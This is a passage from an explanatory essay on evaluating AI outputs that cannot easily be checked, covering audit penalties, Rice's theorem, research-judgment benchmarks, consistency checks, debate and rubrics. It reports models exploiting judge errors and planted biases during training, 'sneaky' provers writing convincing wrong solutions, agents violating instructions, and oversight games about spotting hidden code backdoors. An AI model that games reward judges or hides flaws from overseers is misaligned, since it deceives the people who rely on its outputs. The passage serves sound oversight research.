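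Raising the penalty hardly helps, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that the formula divides by. In a group of eight, no single answer can have an advantage below −2.65, however large its penalty. To discourage the trick in this example, the auditor would have to examine more than 27 percent of the answers. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, does not divide by the standard deviation. The trick's average advantage is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4.75 = −0.025, and a penalty of 5 is just enough to discourage it.

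## What to do when an output cannot be checked

An audit can correct a judge's score or deter a trick only if someone can carry it out. Some outputs cannot be audited at all, or cannot be audited before a decision has to be made.

| Obstacle | Example of an output | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives too late | A forecast that a buried waste container will stay sealed for 500 years | Nobody can wait for the result |
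| The test costs too much or does harm | An estimate of the dose at which a drug kills people | The decisive experiment would kill volunteers |
| No auditor is skilled enough | A long argument in a new field of mathematics, with no formal version | The few specialists can't follow it |
| There is no agreed standard | Advice on whether a company should close a plant | Competent experts rank the same advice differently |
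| The claim covers every possible input | A promise that a chatbot will never reveal a password | Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried |

A shortage of skilled auditors can get worse as models improve. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which a model checked answers without an answer key. It rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. It also rejected 49 percent of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

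Some work, such as business advice, has no agreed standard. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 experienced professionals write 413 questions about European business decisions and grade six models' answers. Two experts ranked each set of answers without knowing which model had written which. The Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.34, which means that, leaving ties aside, they put a pair of answers in the same order about 67 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. Much of the disagreement averaged out over many questions, and about 150 were enough to rank the six models reliably. That averaging doesn't help a manager who has one question and two conflicting recommendations.

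### Claims about every input

Suppose a model writes a program meant to double any whole number. Running it on a million numbers might reveal an error, but it can't show that the program works for every number. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved, in a theorem published in 1953, that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it doubles its input.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input, as distinct from how its code is written. Take any property of this kind that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The proof for doubling uses Turing's result that no procedure can decide whether every program halts:

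1. Take any program P and any input x. The aim is to find out whether P halts on x.
2. Write a new program Q. When Q receives a number n, it first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then returns 2n.
3. If P halts on x, Q doubles every number. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything.
4. A tool that could decide whether Q doubles its input would therefore also decide whether P halts on x, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

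The same construction works for other behavior if the last step in Q is changed. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that returns n + n doubles its input. A checking tool can also avoid the problem by answering "unknown" for some programs, accepting only simple ones (as with the rule against loops described earlier), or requiring the author to supply a formal proof.

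Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads prompts up to a fixed length and does a fixed amount of computation. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to try. A random sample can't rule out a failure on an untested prompt, and it reveals little about the inputs an attacker would look for.

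### How well people and models judge research ideas

Research proposals are hard to check because carrying one out can take months, carrying them all out would cost too much, and experts disagree about which ones are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore measured something easier, how often a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs.

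Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49 percent. Agreement reached 68 percent only for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which were less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77 percent of these pairs.

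The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, and the results of the other 18 were statistically compatible with guessing. Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score typically varies by about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to reach about 60 percent. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was set to reason for longer, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These two results suggest some real ability, but they come from the same small benchmark.

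Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points.

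Readers of the post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss their judgments. The benchmark's developers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is very little for a considered opinion.

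The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which were worthwhile. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, each researcher picks it 87 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers would then agree 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77 percent of the time, as in the benchmark. A model that always picked the better proposal would score only 87 percent, because the other 13 percent of the labels would be wrong.

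### Audits of finished research

A finished paper gives an auditor more to examine than a proposal does. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from unpublished conference submissions, so that AI agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote two papers, and the submissions' original authors reviewed and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues also read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes violated their instructions.

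Few people could have been better qualified to review those papers, though someone who has already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Two cases are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. Even if agents succeeded on 75 percent of such questions, they would fail on both of two randomly chosen ones about 6 percent of the time.

Some developers use AI reviewers instead of human experts. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own research questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop but not for a main conference. Nobody compared the AI reviewers' standards with human reviewers' decisions, so it is unclear whether a real workshop would have accepted any of the papers.

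Another option is to ask whether an employer would accept the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is one organization's standard, but it is closer to what a user needs than a reviewer's score is.

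### Asking for something that can be checked

Users can sometimes change the request to get an output they can check. An investor who wants to know whether a company is well run might ask for a revenue forecast with a date and a range. A software buyer can ask for a proof along with the program. But the new output may answer a different question. A badly run company can meet its revenue forecast, for example, so the user has to judge how much of the original question the new output answers.

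Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model writes a solution and a weaker but trusted model checks its reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Kirchner and colleagues that trains both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, which writes wrong solutions that look convincing. The aim is reasoning that people and smaller models can check accurately. Recchia and colleagues note that it is unknown how well this carries over to harder problems and other subjects. If solutions were harder to check there, part of the reason might be that even the helpful prover had begun to use bad arguments.

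Even if an output can't be fully checked, an auditor can still check parts of it. For a research paper, that might mean rerunning the code, recalculating the statistics and opening the cited sources. The system that chose its own questions makes this easier by publishing its code, plans and records with each paper. A paper can pass all of these checks and still address a question that doesn't matter. The AI reviewers rated those five papers low on novelty and generality, which these checks don't measure.

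### Consistency across related questions

A consistency check compares answers that have to fit together, so it can find errors even when the right answer is unknown. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 55 percent chance that it will fail. The two should total 100 percent, but they total 115. Whatever the right probability is, at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more.

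Swapping the order of two research proposals is the same kind of check. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, which stops the order from favoring one proposal but doesn't make the average right. Similarly, a model that gives the bill a 90 percent chance of passing and a 10 percent chance of failing is consistent, even if every informed observer expects the bill to fail.

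Agreement among several answers can also substitute for an answer key. In one training method, the model answers each question many times, and the program rewards the answers that match the most common one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of questions at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. To see how, suppose that all eight answers to a sum are wrong, two of them are 11, and the other six are all different. The program wrongly rewards the two 11s but correctly gives the other six nothing, so 75 percent of its rewards are right.

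This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 percent as its reward rose. Short runs on small sets of problems have gone better, and one raised a model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

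A small amount of outside checking made a large difference in two experiments. In one, the most common answer counted only if the system could also prove it in Lean. One of the resulting models averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained with the correct answers. In the other, obtaining correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

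Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent judges, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found that nine leading LLM judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### Trials, outcomes and reversible decisions

A small trial lets people observe a proposal's effects instead of predicting them. If a model proposes a new bus timetable for a city, the city can try it on one route for a month. The trial will show missed connections on that route, but not what happens when all the routes change together or when it snows. It will also show little about rare events such as accidents.

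Waiting for the outcome can show whether a forecast was right, but many outcomes are only rough guides to quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models cited a similar range of work and took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.

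A proposal that nobody else pursued could be a bad idea or a good one that everybody missed. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak. However, the ratings were predictions of success, and nobody has yet observed whether the ideas would succeed.

*TastyBench* uses another outcome, the rate at which a paper gains citations. Its developers found leading models quite bad at predicting this rate, but suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research quality. Peer reviews arrive sooner than citations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to label 1,099 real research proposals as sound or unsound, and had experts judge 327 of these directly. They call the review-based labels proxies.

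Outcomes are also usually known only for the options somebody chose. If a funder rejects a proposal on a model's advice, nobody finds out whether the research would have succeeded. To measure how often such advice is wrong, the funder has to fund some rejected proposals at random.

When no check is good enough, people can still limit the damage that an error can do. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's database changes are wrong and each wrong change costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $50 per change. If staff notice 80 percent of the errors in time and a backup lets them recover 90 percent of the loss from those errors, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × $1,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = $14. The backup doesn't help with errors that nobody notices. It also can't undo the publication of a private medical record, so a company might let a model edit records unsupervised but require a person to approve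 anything sent outside the company.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models could help a weaker judge, which might be a person or a smaller model, by arguing against each other. Each debater is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's errors, and the judge has to understand only the points on which they disagree.

A long sum shows how this can save work. Suppose debater A states a total for 1,024 numbers, and debater B says it is wrong. A has to state the total of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to A's original total. If that total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, so B picks a half with a wrong total. They repeat the process on that half, and after ten rounds one number is left, which the judge looks up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023. A false claim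 always loses if B knows the right totals. If A's claim is true, A can answer every challenge truthfully and win.

In theory, a judge with limited time who hears from only one adviser can settle questions in NP, where a short proof is enough. If the judge instead hears two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

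Perfect play is a strong assumption. In the sum example, B has to know which half is wrong. A dishonest debater might give an argument with thousands of steps and an error neither side can find, so B may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Their guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in estimating the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Both versions also assume that the judge gets the final small question right, which is easy for a number in a list but much harder for a question of taste.

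In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a story and had judges answer questions about it without seeing the text. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time with debate and 48 percent without it, compared with 88 and 60 percent for human judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

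Debate is also less reliable when the honest side is weaker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games in which one model tries to catch another out to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 Elo points stronger. At that gap, a chess player would win about ten games for each one lost. The estimated success rate was 10 percent for finding a backdoor hidden in code and 51.7 percent for debate, which would still be a poor basis for trusting a powerful model. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

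Recchia and colleagues expect that the benefits of debate might shrink as problems get harder. Judges might find the arguments more difficult, or debaters on both sides might find that misleading arguments win more often. Only the second would mean that debate rewards dishonesty, and counting correct verdicts doesn't show which is happening. Recchia and colleagues therefore collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming in which experts had marked the errors. Some of their examples are arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. A debater who wins with one of these has been rewarded for a bad argument, even though the judge's verdict is right.

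These experiments all depend on questions with known answers. If nobody knows which of two research proposals is better, an experiment can show whether debate makes judges agree, but not whether it leads them to the better proposal.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points for each, that a judge applies to an output. Developers use rubrics to train models on medical advice, science and open-ended writing, where they often have no answer key. The total is a proxy score, even though each criterion looks like a check, because an output can meet the criteria without being good. For the summary of the Cardelan trials, the invented blood-pressure drug, a rubric might award a point for mentioning kidney damage, and a summary that says "kidney damage is nothing to worry about" would earn that point.

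Scoring with a rubric can go wrong because the judge is mistaken about whether an output meets a criterion, or because the criteria are the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that separates these problems. Compared with a panel of leading models, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3 percent on medical criteria and 19.8 percent on scientific ones. During training with the weak medical judge, the model learned to exploit those errors. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 percent.

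A stronger judge prevented that rise but didn't fix the rubric, because a better judge only applies the criteria more accurately, including those that reward the wrong things. When other models compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. Nobody audited these preferences, so they could be wrong too, but they suggest that training can raise a rubric score while making the answers worse.

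A stronger judge can also be fooled. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that scored highly with the more capable judge the researchers used as their standard. These answers won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In a third study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 training steps. An AI agent that examined the training runs without seeing the judge flagged all six.

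Rubrics written using reference answers produced a model that scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, while rubrics written without them produced one that scored 32.0. In another experiment, leaving out some criteria did limited harm, but reversing their meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Developers who can't think of every criterion may therefore do better with a short list they are sure about than with a long one that includes doubtful criteria.

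*EuroExec* also shows how the design of a rubric can affect a comparison. The business experts' own answers to 33 of the questions met 94.9 percent of the checklist items, while the best model met 61.9 percent on the full set. But the same experts had written the checklists, and they had rewritten each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a small model met no more than 60 percent of the items. Both choices widen the gap between the experts and the models. The stronger evidence for the experts comes from blind rankings by other experts, 74 percent of which placed the business experts' answer above every model's.

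Rubrics still have advantages over asking a judge for an overall impression. In *EuroExec*, two experts' rankings agreed more when based on the checklist (a correlation of 0.43) than on overall preference (0.34). Gupta and Joshi report that training with a checklist-based judge produced better models than training with specialized reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on a standard test of such judges. One possible reason is that many specific criteria are harder to satisfy with a single trick.

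A rubric also makes the standard visible, whereas a reward model has no list of criteria to read. A doctor who reads the Cardelan rubric can point out that it lacks a criterion for whether the summary describes the kidney damage accurately, and can add one before training starts. Some criteria may be checkable, such as whether the summary gives the correct number of patients. For those, a developer can replace the judge with a comparison against the trial's published results.
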